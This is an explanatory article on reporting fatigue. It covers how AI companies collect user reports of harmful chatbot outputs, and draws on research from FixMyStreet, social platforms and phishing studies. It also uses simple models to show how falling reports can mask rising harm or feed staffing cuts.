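# How user reporting fatigue distorts the harm and misuse signals AI companies monitor

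## How AI companies hear about harm from users

AI companies learn about the harm their products do partly through voluntary reports. A user of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT may flag an answer that encouraged self-harm. A hobbyist may write to Anthropic about a trick that defeats the safeguards of its chatbot, Claude. Staff and software sort these reports, and the totals can roughly indicate how much harm a product is doing.

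User reports are a useful measure of harm only while people keep sending them. Someone who has reported three bad answers and heard nothing may not bother to report the fourth, and if enough people do the same, the number of reports falls while the harm continues. Reporting fatigue is this drop in a person's willingness to report after earlier reports, caused by the effort, the lack of a response, or both. Most of the evidence on it comes from social platforms, public services and policing. AI companies have published little of their own, so it is unclear how well those findings apply to chatbots.

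### The channels

A user report is a deliberate message telling a company that some content, conduct or model output is harmful or breaks its rules. Users usually start a report with a button inside the product. As of June 2026, OpenAI instructs ChatGPT users to tap the thumbs-down button, tap "Select an issue", choose "Safety or Legal concern" and follow the prompts. Conversations shared by link and GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that users build for one another, have their own report options. Automated systems and a trained team review the reports, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

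OpenAI also has a web form, which takes more work. On the *Report Content* page, the reporter provides any links and attests that the report is truthful and complete. A reporter who says the material is illegal also explains why in detail and names the law if possible. The reporter should then get a confirmation of receipt. If OpenAI acts on a policy violation, it notifies the content's owner.

Users are less certain to learn the outcome of their reports. In *Transparency & content moderation* (May 2026), OpenAI commits to telling people who file reports whether it took action, "as appropriate". For people in the UK, it aims to finish reviews within ten business days, and according to OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act*, it follows up only if it needs more information or has some to share. A UK user who has heard nothing after two weeks cannot tell whether reviewers rejected the report, acted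 on it or never reached it.

A small outside test suggests that replies are rare. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and sent 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT answers through the web form. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records one reply within two weeks, which did not identify the report it answered. This is weak evidence because the test used one account on one day, and the researchers could not see what staff did with the other 19 reports. The response rate, meaning the share of reports that get a substantive answer or an action rather than only an automatic receipt, could therefore be higher than one in twenty.

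The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms and search engines, requires services to acknowledge a user's report and to give timely notice of their decision on it. Large services have trouble complying with the second duty. The accounting firm KPMG found that 43% of the 2024/2025 audit reports on such services gave a negative opinion on it. ChatGPT will soon face the same audits because the European Commission placed it in the law's strictest tier on 31 August 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May puts the deadline for compliance at January 2027.

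Anthropic takes reports through a wider range of channels. Its *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* lists a report button on shared Claude conversations, a separate form for complaints about Claude's outputs, and an email address for safety problems. Anthropic asks that emailed reports include enough detail for staff to reproduce the problem. An older Anthropic help page, *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content*, said that reports made with the thumbs-down button went to the Trust and Safety team. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a policy-tracking site's 2026 copy of the company's rules, still mentions the button.

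Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* page lists three ways for users to report problems with Gemini, the company's chatbot. They can press "Bad response" and pick a reason such as "Offensive / Unsafe", send a general problem report from the help menu, or choose "Report legal issue" under an answer. Specially trained teams review the feedback, but the page includes no promise of a reply.

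An explicit rating, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a model's answer, is the easiest message for a user to send because it takes one tap. Neither Anthropic nor Google promises to reply to it. Ratings are used for product and research work as well as safety. Anthropic's help page *Is my data used for model training?* lists analysing its services, research, studying user behaviour and training models. Unless the user adds a reason, a thumbs-down doesn't show whether the answer was dull or dangerous, and the users who rate answers may not be representative of those who don't.

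Users who tap to send feedback also give up some privacy, though this is less obvious. Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years. If a user has turned off activity saving, Google ordinarily keeps their chats for 72 hours. But under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, sending feedback shares the last 24 hours of chats, and the company keeps reviewed material for up to three years. Both companies detach the feedback from the user's account. This protects the user but probably also makes it harder to reply personally, since whoever reads the conversation may not know whom to write to.

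Support messages suit people whose problem doesn't fit any of the reporting options, such as a parent worried about a child's chats. The sender has to explain the case from the beginning but can expect some kind of exchange, though it may start with an AI system. In October 2026, OpenAI's page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* listed an AI chat interface as the single point of contact for EU users and also gave a phone number. The company aims to respond in a timely way. Anthropic monitors an inbox for reports of erroneous, biased or offensive responses from Claude. A complaint about harm that arrives through general support may sit among billing questions until somebody recognises it as a safety matter.

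A red-team submission is a report of a model flaw from someone who went looking for it, paid or unpaid. Security researchers and hobbyists send most of these, and they spend more time on reporting than anyone else. They need hours of trial and error to find a flaw, then have to describe it well enough for the company to repeat the result. Anthropic has a form for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards across many harmful queries, but the form covers only those that draw out information about biological threats. The company thanks senders but doesn't commit to a reply or timetable. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) lists a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and a red teaming network among the company's programmes.

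### Detection that needs no volunteer

Companies also look for harm without waiting for a complaint. Their main tool is the classifier, a program that scores a message or image for signs of a particular kind of harm. OpenAI combines classifiers with reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers then read the flagged conversation in context and dismiss it, act against the account or refer it for deeper investigation. If they see an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police.

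Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models and can run several at once, each to detect one type of harm. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes proactive detection and user reporting as two pillars of one system. Google has human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, even if no user has reported them, and judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful. OpenAI's EU report for 2024 described investigators who search specific services for specific abuses, such as scams.

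Classifiers are not subject to reporting fatigue, but they make mistakes. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* acknowledges both false alarms and misses. Human review is limited by staffing. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages.

Chatbots need this kind of detection more than social networks do. On a social network, the target of a threat usually sees it and can report it. Someone who gets a chatbot's help with a scam has no reason to complain about the answer, and the eventual victim never sees the conversation. A company can learn from user reports about answers that upset or endangered the user, and about material that people have shared, but it will learn very little about misuse that succeeded in private.

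### How much online services relied on reports in 2021

The best account of how providers weigh the two kinds of detection is now dated. For *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (2022), Pfefferkorn surveyed 13 people at 11 companies and organisations between April and June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Their services ranged from Lobste.rs, a link-sharing site with about 2,000 monthly users, to WhatsApp, with about two billion.

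All 13 respondents used reports from users or outsiders to deal with abuse, and nine used automated scanning of content. Pfefferkorn asked which of three methods (scanning, metadata or user reports) best detected each of 12 types of abuse. User reports came first for nine types, including harassment, hate speech, self-harm and terrorism. Scanning came far ahead for child sexual abuse imagery and tied with user reports for grooming and similar offences, while all three methods tied for spam. Even among the nine respondents that used scanning, user reports led for seven types.

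The same services often gave users no way to report that abuse. Of the 12 with in-app reporting, 11 said users could report spam, eight said they could report hate speech and seven said they could report self-harm, although a few respondents did not know or had a single button for all reports.

Pfefferkorn recruited largely through professional contacts, relied on respondents' own accounts, and did not define "most useful", so the rankings reflect informed opinion, not measured performance. They also cover messaging and social services, where recipients can complain, and predate classifiers that companies build from large language models. The rankings support the view that experienced safety staff once relied heavily on volunteers, but they don't show how much OpenAI or Anthropic relies on them in 2026.

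### From messages to a monitored number

A person or program sorts each user report into a category, and the company adds up the reports in each category over a week or a month. It may divide each total by the number of conversations to get a rate, compare that rate with earlier periods, and set an alert for sudden jumps.

How a company counts reports affects what the totals mean. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* separates notices, which people submit, from moderation the company began on its own initiative. It sorts notices by the violation the reporter alleged, even where reviewers found a different violation or none. An increase in self-harm notices therefore shows only that allegations increased. The notices come from trusted flaggers, which are organisations with a formal role in reporting, as well as from ordinary users. OpenAI warns that differences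 in user behaviour, among other factors, limit comparisons between services and between periods.

Growth in the number of users can also make report counts misleading. Slaughter and May reported that ChatGPT passed 120 million EU users in late 2025, and OpenAI reported an average of 185.6 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search feature over the six months to September 2026. If the two figures count people in the same way, reports could have risen by about half even if users encountered harm as often as before and were just as likely to report it.

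Dividing by conversations corrects for growth, but the resulting rate still depends on both how much harm people notice and their reporting propensity, the share of noticed incidents that they report. A hundred reports might come from 200 noticed incidents if people reported half of them, or from 10,000 if they reported one in a hundred. The people with the worst experiences may also be the least likely to report them. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, because the chance of recording a case depends on what the count should measure.

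To separate the two quantities, a company needs a measure of incidents that does not depend on anyone choosing to report them. One candidate is prevalence, the share of all content or conversations that is harmful, which analysts estimate from a random sample. Published enforcement totals are a poor substitute. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. More abuse could explain the rise, but so could better detection or stricter enforcement, and the company also bans people for breaking its rules on supported countries. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Neither company publishes a total for user reports alongside these figures.

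### Fatigue and other reasons for silence

People also stay silent for reasons unrelated to fatigue. Many never notice the harm. A user who believes a confident but wrong answer about a drug dose has no reason to complain. Reporting propensity excludes such incidents because it measures only the share of noticed harms that people report.

Some users notice harm but cannot find how to report it. ChatGPT users have to guess that clicking thumbs-down leads to a safety report. Gemini users with school accounts can rate an answer but cannot explain their rating.

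Some people don't report harm because they are afraid to. A report can expose the reporter's own prompts, which may be embarrassing or break the rules. Companies also warn people against misusing the reporting process. Anthropic may, after a warning, stop handling notices from users who often send manifestly unfounded ones. In May 2026, OpenAI gave such notices as an example of misuse that could lead it to take action. By July, the version on its Italian site, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, had kept the warning but dropped the example, so users had to guess what counts as misuse.

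Reporting fatigue develops only in people who have reported before, when the experience has made them think another report is less likely to change anything or has used up their patience. Other obstacles, such as a hidden button or a fear of consequences, can stop even a first report. An analyst cannot separate these causes using a single month's total and would have to follow the same people from one report to the next. This is difficult with ratings that Anthropic and Google have already detached from the accounts that sent them.

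## Why people stop reporting when nothing happens

People learn from what happens after they send a report, and this affects whether they send another. *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, by Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, examines this process on FixMyStreet, a British website where residents report potholes, broken streetlights, graffiti and other local problems. The site forwards each report to the responsible council.

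### Weighing effort against effect

Sjoberg and colleagues describe the choice with a short equation:

R = P × B − C

A person reports when P × B exceeds C, where P is how likely they think a report is to change anything, B is the benefit to them if it does, and C is the time and effort that reporting takes. The net reward, R, is a proxy for how likely they are to report.

The equation comes from the theory of voting, but it predicts turnout poorly. One vote almost never decides an election, so P is close to zero and even a little effort should deter people from voting, yet millions vote. The equation fits pothole reports better, because a report takes a few minutes online and can be enough on its own to get the hole filled.

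Sjoberg and colleagues assume that B and C stay much the same over time, so changes in a person's behaviour come mainly from P. A fix raises P, or confirms it if it was already high, and a report that leads nowhere lowers P.

They give no formula for the revision, but a simple rule shows how it could work. Suppose a new user starts as if they had already seen one report succeed and one fail, so they think a report has an even chance of success. After each report they add the result to the tally, and P is the share of successes. A useful response is worth 10 units to them. The table shows this user's run of unanswered reports, first on a channel where the burden of reporting is 2 units and then on one where it is 4.

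| Unanswered reports so far | P | Net reward if C = 2 | Net reward if C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.0 | −2.0 |

The user stops after three reports on the channel that takes less effort, because a fourth would gain them nothing, and after one report on the channel that takes more. They would be far more patient if the first report had worked, because it would then take seven unanswered reports in a row to lower P to 0.20.

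These invented numbers illustrate why people would give up sooner on a reporting channel that takes more effort. If the model is right, OpenAI's web form loses disappointed users faster than its thumbs-down button does, but OpenAI has not published the data needed to test this.

Effort can also cause fatigue without any change in P. If a person finds each report more tiresome than the last, C rises until reporting is no longer worth it, even if the company answers every time. Sjoberg and colleagues hold C constant, so their model covers only the fatigue that comes from unanswered reports.

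### Who came back to FixMyStreet

The study used the site's records, which began in February 2007 and contained 399,364 reports by 154,957 users. The median user sent one report, while the most active sent 2,108.

In the raw data, 24.1% of users whose first problem was marked as fixed within 35 days sent a second report, compared with 13.6% of the rest. This comparison is misleading because the reporters themselves made 79.9% of the "fixed" marks. Someone who returns to the site to update a report is probably keener than average and might well have reported again anyway.

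Sjoberg and colleagues therefore dropped every user who had marked their own first problem as fixed, so any remaining fix on record came from the council or another resident. They also kept only councils where another user had previously marked a problem as fixed, so that every report had some chance of being marked as fixed. This left 78,626 users, of whom 3,655 had a fix recorded within 35 days.

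The 35-day cutoff ensured that the supposed cause came before the effect. A fix counted only if someone recorded it within 35 days of the first report, and a further report counted only if it came after that point and within a year. The cutoff also fell a week after an automatic email asking users for an update, which had produced a burst of "fixed" marks. Another 4,134 users whose fixes were recorded after day 35 were counted as having none, which probably made the estimated effect too small.

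Sjoberg and colleagues estimate that 18.2% of users report again after a fix, compared with 11.6% without one, a difference of 6.6 percentage points, or a 57% increase. These final estimates adjust for the date, the council, the type of problem and whether the user attached a photo, which they took as a sign of commitment. The difference stayed at around six points for every cutoff they tried between 15 and 60 days.

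This was an observational study, so something other than the fix may explain part of the gap. Councils might respond faster to clear, constructive reports, and the people who write them might be more likely to return. Sjoberg and colleagues had no measure of how well people wrote, so they couldn't rule this out. They did check whether some users reported easier problems, by adding 187 detailed categories to the model, and the result barely changed.

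The restriction on who marked the fix may introduce its own bias. It removes keen users from the unfixed group if they marked their own problem as fixed, but keeps them in the fixed group if somebody else marked it first. When Sjoberg and colleagues put the dropped users back and counted them as unfixed, the effect shrank but remained strongly positive. The 57% figure is best treated as a rough estimate of the effect.

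The study also groups people by whether a fix was recorded, not by whether the council replied. If a council wrote back to explain why it would not repair a pavement, the report would still count as unfixed. Many people who never returned may also have had nothing else to report. The records do not count the problems that people noticed and ignored, so they cannot directly show how likely people are to report a problem they notice.

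The effect of a first fix on long-term reporting is less certain. Sjoberg and colleagues also modelled how many reports each user sent over the rest of the year. They call the effect of a first fix small and conclude that a person's inclination to take part matters more. Their table does not quite match that description, because the coefficient for a fix (0.684) is larger than the one for a photo (0.456), which they use as a marker of inclination.

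By the main estimates, nearly two thirds of the people who reported again after a fix would have done so without one. Even among users whose problem was fixed, more than four in five did not report again during the study period. Whether people expect a response explains some of the difference between those who keep reporting and those who stop, but a good deal must depend on habit, temperament and how many potholes they come across.

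### Repairs that changed other people's minds

An experiment in Buenos Aires gives stronger causal evidence. For *Broken Cities*, Trucco (2017) worked with the city government to randomise extra repairs of broken sidewalks that residents had reported. A repair increased complaints about other problems on that block and the adjoining ones by about 20%, mostly within the following month.

Two further results suggest that the repairs changed what people expected of the city. Complaints rose more when the city had responded quickly. They did not rise after utility companies made repairs. Those repairs might also have drawn attention to the state of the street, but they gave no sign that the city was responding to complaints.

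However, the extra complaints came from other residents, most of whom had not complained before during the period studied. The people who had originally asked for the repairs wrote again only to report faults in the new sidewalk. This is hard to reconcile with the FixMyStreet result, in which the original reporters were the ones who came back. Perhaps people who complain already believe that complaining works, so a repair does little to change their view, while their neighbours had assumed that complaining was pointless. The FixMyStreet estimate may also still reflect differences between the users as well as the effect of the fix.

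Dipoppa and Grossman (2020), in *The Effect of Election Proximity on Government Responsiveness and Citizens' Participation*, used the different dates of local elections across English districts as another way to separate cause from effect. Councils dealt with street problems faster in the months before a vote. Residents also sent more reports through FixMyStreet then, and the increase came from districts with more responsive governments. Greater attention to local problems before an election would not easily explain why the rise depended on how well the council responded.

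Both studies suggest that people can form expectations without sending a report themselves. They may see a repaired sidewalk or hear about it from a neighbour. ChatGPT users have little chance to learn this way, because they can't see a stranger's report or what OpenAI did about it. They have to rely more on their own experience and what they read about the company.

### What people who flag posts say about silence

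Website records show who came back but not why. For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 social media users about flagging, the platforms' term for reporting a post or account. All had flagged something in the month before, and most belonged to marginalised groups, whom the researchers favoured because they are more exposed to online harm.

Inaction by the platform frustrated participants most. Some had received an acknowledgement or even a promise of action, then found the post still up weeks later. Participants with such experiences said they felt less motivated and were less likely to flag in future. A few had come to see flagging as a "smokescreen" and, according to Zhang and colleagues, had stopped altogether.

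Others became more selective. One learned to "pick and choose" because platforms so often ignored their flags. Another saw a post claiming that a sexual assault victim was lying and thought it should come down, but did not flag it because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. In the model, these users had a separate P for each kind of content. They would stop reporting first in the categories where they expected the platform to do nothing, however harmful they thought the posts were.

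Participants sometimes assumed a report had worked even when they heard nothing back. Three thought a platform had removed the content they flagged because it had disappeared from their feeds. Chatbot users have even less evidence to judge by. A flagged post either stays up or disappears, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so a better answer may have nothing to do with an earlier report.

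Flagging also took effort. Participants struggled to fit what they had seen into the platform's categories, and some kept checking whether a post was still up. People from minority groups said they saw abuse more often and so had more of this work. For them, C may have risen while P fell.

Interviews are good at uncovering reasons like these, including some that researchers would not have thought to look for in a database. They can show that some people become discouraged after a platform ignores them, but not how common this is or how many reports a company loses as a result. Surveys of abuse victims are better suited to those questions. Interview participants may also misremember, or blame the platform for a loss of interest that had other causes. When participants say they intend to flag less, that is weaker evidence than a record of them doing so.

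The choice of participants probably affected the results in both directions. Because every participant had flagged content recently, the study missed people who gave up years ago. It also over-represented groups that see a lot of abuse, who may tire of reporting sooner than the average user. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot generalise from a sample of this size and kind.

### How silence outlasts its cause

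If people stop reporting because they get no reply, answering later reports may not bring them back. They no longer send reports that could be answered, so they don't find out when the service improves.

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called the general problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Denrell and March showed that when people and organisations repeat what has worked and drop what hasn't, they become biased against options that at first seem worse than they are.

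The bias arises because people correct a wrong opinion only if they try the thing again. Someone who thinks too highly of a restaurant goes back and learns otherwise, but someone who had one unlucky meal there stays away and keeps the wrong opinion. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter that reviews the research, uses the same example and explains that even a rational learner can have this bias.

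The user in the table above shows how this could apply to reporting. If the company answered half of all reports, chosen at random, one new user in eight would still get no answer to their first three reports. These users would stop reporting with P at 0.20, when the true figure was 0.50, and would not find out if the company later began to answer nine reports in ten. Users whose first reports happened to be answered would start out too optimistic, but they would keep reporting, and their estimates would move towards the true figure.

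This can happen even when people don't stop reporting completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory to learners who only cut back on an option they think is inferior. A user who now reports one bad answer in ten still learns something about how the company responds, but slowly and from very few cases.

Denrell and March found that people are more willing to try risky or new options when they learn slowly or remember past results less reliably. By the same logic, a user who has forgotten last year's disappointment may try reporting again. But slow learners also persist longer with options that really are bad.

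This theory is about choice and learning in general, and applying it to user reports is an inference. The closest evidence is about trust. *Hot Stove Effect*, an online summary of the research, describes work in which people underestimated how trustworthy others were. They avoided those they distrusted, so they never had the experience that would have proved them wrong.

According to the same summary, other people can break the pattern by exposing someone to things they would have avoided. Something like this seems to have happened in Buffalo, New York, where city staff visit a few blocks at a time to haul away rubbish, remove graffiti and board up vacant houses, whether or not residents have complained. According to the Bloomberg Harvard City Leadership Initiative's *When Residents Report* (2025), residents of visited properties were 42% more likely to report drug crime over the next six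 months than residents of similar properties that were not visited. They were also 9% more likely to report service needs such as rubbish removal.

The Buffalo researchers concluded that reporting had increased but the problems themselves had not. In focus groups, some residents who had felt neglected said the clean-up persuaded them that the city was worth engaging with. Others mentioned respectful contact with police and staff, or a stronger sense of ownership in the neighbourhood, so expecting the city to respond more was only part of the explanation. The researchers compared statistically matched properties rather than randomly assigned ones, so the two sets may have differed in ways the data did not capture.

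Silence can also last because it gives the organisation that receives the reports less reason to act. In Trucco's model, citizens complain if the value of a fix, multiplied by the chance that the government will make it, is at least as great as the trouble of complaining. More citizens therefore complain when the government is more likely to act. The government wins public support by acting and loses complainants' support if it does nothing, so it is also more likely to act when more citizens complain.

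Under some conditions, this produces two stable outcomes. Either many people complain and the government responds, or few complain and the government has little reason to act, which confirms their low expectations. From the second outcome, a small improvement in service raises complaints only temporarily, but a large enough one can move the city to the first permanently.

AI companies are not city governments, and it is unclear how much support they lose by ignoring a report. But a company could fall into a similar trap if it assigned reviewers by report volume. A category with few reports would get few reviewers, replies would slow down, and the remaining reporters would have less reason to keep reporting. Replies would not reach people who had already stopped reporting, so the company would need another way to get them back.

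### Employees who kept reporting

The best evidence against reporting fatigue comes from office email. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months from July 2019. The company sent each employee eight simulated phishing messages, which imitate emails criminals use to steal passwords, and added a button to its email program for reporting anything suspicious.

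Reports arrived at a steady rate throughout, and Lain and colleagues concluded that there was no significant "reporting fatigue". They could be more confident about this than a social platform could, because the company had sent the simulated messages and knew how many there were. A fall in reports would have meant that employees were spotting or reporting a smaller share.

Employees reported simulated messages at a steady but low rate of about 9% (11,035 of 117,864). More than 70% of participants never reported any email, and among those who did, nine in ten sent six reports or fewer over the whole period. The total could have stayed steady even as individuals tired of reporting, if new reporters replaced those who gave up. Lain and colleagues analysed the overall rate and did not show whether the people who reported in the first months were still reporting at the end.

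Feedback may have helped keep people reporting. The company randomly chose half of the participants to receive the verdict on every email they reported. The other half heard back only when the email was harmless. Lain and colleagues found that people who received positive feedback sent more reports, but they did not say how many more.

The comparison is also weaker than the random assignment suggests. Employees counted as having received positive feedback only if they had reported at least one malicious or simulated email. Employees who were due to get feedback on everything, but reported only harmless messages, were counted in the comparison group. This put some of the least successful reporters in that group, which could have produced a gap even if feedback made no difference.

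The employees in the other half received no reply when they were right, yet the company's total did not visibly drop. If they worked out that the company replied only to mistakes, they may have taken silence as good news. But Lain and colleagues also cite earlier research in which employees were reluctant to report phishing because the process was opaque and responses were slow.

The ease of reporting probably mattered too. The button was in the program where employees read their email, and they could tick a box to say they had opened the link or attachment. With C so low, even a small P would make a report worthwhile.

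A sense of duty could keep people reporting even when P is zero. Political scientists added a term for duty, D, to the voting equation in 1968 to explain why people turn out when their vote will not matter. Sjoberg and colleagues left D out of their model. Adding it gives R = P × B − C + D, so anyone whose D is greater than C will report regardless of what they expect to happen.

A later experiment suggests that duty mattered to employees. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) promised some employees of a large company in Switzerland a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email. The offer did not significantly change how many emails they reported. Almost all 25 employees the researchers interviewed said such a reward would not influence them, and several described reporting as part of their job. However, chocolate is a modest incentive, and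 few interviewees remembered the offer.

More than half of the social media users Zhang and colleagues interviewed believed that every user was responsible for flagging harmful posts, and one compared it to picking up plastic bottles in the street. Some kept flagging despite having little idea what became of their reports, because they were thinking of the friends, children and strangers who might see the post next.

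ChatGPT and Gemini users have a button about as easy to press as the one in the phishing study, but most of the study's other conditions are missing. Reporting is not part of their job, and no simulated messages arrive every few weeks to remind them of the threat. They see a harmful answer in a private conversation, so they may not think of it as something that will hurt others. In this respect they are probably closer to FixMyStreet users than to the employees in the phishing study, except that a FixMyStreet user can check whether the pothole is still there.

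## How falling reports can hide rising harm

Suppose users of a chatbot come across more harm this year than last, but many of them have given up reporting it. Whether the company receives more reports or fewer depends on which change is larger. The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = incidents × share noticed × reporting propensity

An incident here is one harmful answer, message or image, and the share noticed is the fraction of incidents that somebody recognises as harmful. The formula assumes each incident leads to at most one report, which is reasonable for a private chat with one reader but less so for a public post that thousands of people see.

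### When reports fall and harm rises

The table gives an invented example for a chatbot.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100,000 | 130,000 | +30% |
| Share noticed | 60% | 60% | none |
| Reporting propensity | 5% | 3% | −40% |
| Reports | 3,000 | 2,340 | −22% |

The company knows only the last row. Harm has risen by 30%, but a manager who treats reports as a measure of harm would think the product had become safer.

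To find the general condition, let g be the proportional rise in incidents and f the proportional fall in reporting propensity, and hold the share noticed constant. The new number of reports divided by the old one is (1 + g) × (1 − f). Reports fall when this is less than 1, which happens when

f > g / (1 + g)

In the example g is 0.30, so any fall in propensity of more than 23% would be enough to make reports fall. The same condition can be rearranged to give the largest rise in harm that a given fall in propensity can hide:

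g < f / (1 − f)

If users become 10% less likely to report harm, harm can rise by up to 11% without reports increasing. If they become 25% less likely, it can rise by up to 33%, and if they become half as likely, it can almost double before reports start to increase.

A fall in the share of harms that users notice has the same effect. If that share had dropped from 60% to 50% in the second year, the company would have received only 1,950 reports. The share could drop if a chatbot's wrong answers became more convincing, even if users were just as willing to report the mistakes they noticed.

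Reports can also rise while harm falls. Suppose a company makes its report button easier to find, and propensity rises from 5% to 8% while incidents fall from 100,000 to 80,000. Reports rise from 3,000 to 3,840, making the product look more dangerous even though it has become safer.

City governments have the same difficulty when they rely on residents to report fallen trees or broken roads. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few hazards or few people who report them, which researchers call the benchmark problem. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) proves that, under its model, no analysis can separate the two explanations if the city discards duplicate reports.

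They solve this by using duplicate reports to estimate the reporting rate. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree is there, and later reports show how often people report such a tree. The rate is the number of later reports divided by the total time the trees remained open to reporting. If residents sent 50 further reports over a combined 1,000 days, the rate would be 0.05 a day, and a new hazard would wait 20 days on average for its first report.

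Liu and colleagues applied the method to over 100,000 reports in New York and over 900,000 in Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported comparable problems three times as quickly as others. People also reported more dangerous hazards faster, so the worst incidents in this setting were not the most likely to go unreported. The method relies on many people seeing the same hazard, so it cannot help with a private chatbot conversation, which usually has only one witness.

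### How much harm could fatigue hide?

The FixMyStreet estimates by Sjoberg and colleagues give a rough sense of scale. If councils went from fixing every problem to fixing none, the share of users who report again would fall from 18.2% to 11.6%, a drop of about 36%. By the condition above, a drop of that size could hide a rise in harm of up to about 57%. If harm rose further, reports would rise too, though proportionally less than harm.

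This is an illustration, not an estimate for AI products. It uses repeat reporting as a stand-in for how likely people are to report a problem, and chatbot users may react more or less strongly to getting no response than people who report potholes.

Even for street repairs, 57% is probably too high for a typical change in service, because few councils go from fixing everything to fixing nothing. If repeat reporting changes in a straight line between the two estimates, a council that went from fixing 60% of problems to 40% would lose about 8% of repeat reports, enough to hide a 9% rise in harm. First-time reporters, who made about 39% of all reports on FixMyStreet, also weaken the effect because they have had no disappointment of their own.

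However, the drop in reporting could compound with repeated failures, though Sjoberg and colleagues did not test this. Their estimate covers only what happens after a person's first report. If every further failure cut reporting by another 36%, people would report at about a quarter of their original rate after three failures. Reports from that group could then fall even if harm more than tripled.

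### When staffing follows the number of reports

A fall in reports also affects the people who still send them. Suppose a company receives 3,000 reports a month and has enough staff to give 1,500 of them a substantive answer. If reports then fall to 2,400, the response rate depends on whether the company changes its staffing.

| Staffing decision | Answers a month | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all staff | 1,500 | 62.5% |
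| Cut staff by a fifth | 1,200 | 50% |
| Cut staff by a third | 1,000 | 42% |

If the company keeps all its staff, the decline partly corrects itself. The remaining reporters are more likely to get an answer, so they have more reason to report again. But people who have already stopped reporting won't notice the improvement, which limits the recovery.

If the company cuts staff in proportion to reports, this correction disappears. The response rate stays at 50%, and people who find that rate discouraging continue to leave. If the company cuts more deeply, the response rate drops and more people give up, which may seem to justify another cut. Managers might cut this deeply because they expect reports to keep falling. They might also overlook fixed tasks such as training and record-keeping, which mean that losing a fifth of the staff would reduce the number of reports the team answers by more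 than a fifth.

Judging by the FixMyStreet figures, such a spiral would probably be slow. On the same straight-line assumption, lowering the response rate from 50% to 42% would reduce repeat reporting by about 4%. Even if every report came from a repeat reporter, the monthly total would fall only from 2,400 to about 2,310. Keeping all the staff would also do little to reverse the earlier fall, bringing the total back up to only about 2,530. For reports to collapse, silence would have to discourage users much more than it did on FixMyStreet, or the company would have to make several deep cuts in a row.

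Twitter, now X, provides a partial test. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, published figures obtained from the company in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024). Between October 2022, when Elon Musk bought Twitter, and May 2023, trust and safety staff fell by 30%, from 4,062 to 2,849. The median time to respond to a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 hours to 12 for tweets and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages.

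Australian users sent about 23% more reports of hateful conduct per day after the sale, up from roughly 3,100 to 3,800. The totals were about 865,000 in the nine months before the sale and about 830,000 in the seven months after it.

This counts against a rapid spiral, but it does not show that people were as willing to report as before, because there may have been more hate to report. eSafety cites Institute for Strategic Dialogue research that found antisemitic tweets in English roughly doubled after the sale. If everything Australians considered hateful had grown as fast, reports per incident would have fallen by about 40%. But antisemitic tweets are only one kind of hate, and the researchers did not limit their count to tweets Australians saw.

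Users may also have already had low expectations. Twitter agreed that a report showed hateful conduct in 0.86% of cases before the sale and 0.75% after it. Users who were used to those odds might not have minded waiting two more hours.

Twitter had no automated tools for finding hateful conduct in direct messages. It identified just 18 hateful direct messages in the 16 months covered by the notice, all from user reports. If recipients had stopped reporting, that number would have dropped to zero no matter how much abuse they received.

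Reports can also distort how a company divides its staff between kinds of harm. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that sends an officer to one of two areas each day. The more incidents an area has on record, the more likely the officer is to go there. The officer then records any crime they find, which makes another visit more likely.

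If the records contain only what the officer finds, small differences keep growing. With a crime rate of 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually spends almost all their time in the second. Residents' reports come in whether or not the officer is there, so they reduce this bias, but Ensign and colleagues found that they do not remove it.

Their formula can also show what happens if residents tire of reporting. Suppose the crime rate is 10% in the first area and 20% in the second, so the first has a third of all crime, and the police give equal weight to residents' reports and officers' discoveries. If residents of both areas report in proportion to crime, the first area gets about 27% of visits instead of the 33% it should have. If its residents then report half as often, its share of visits drops to about 15%.

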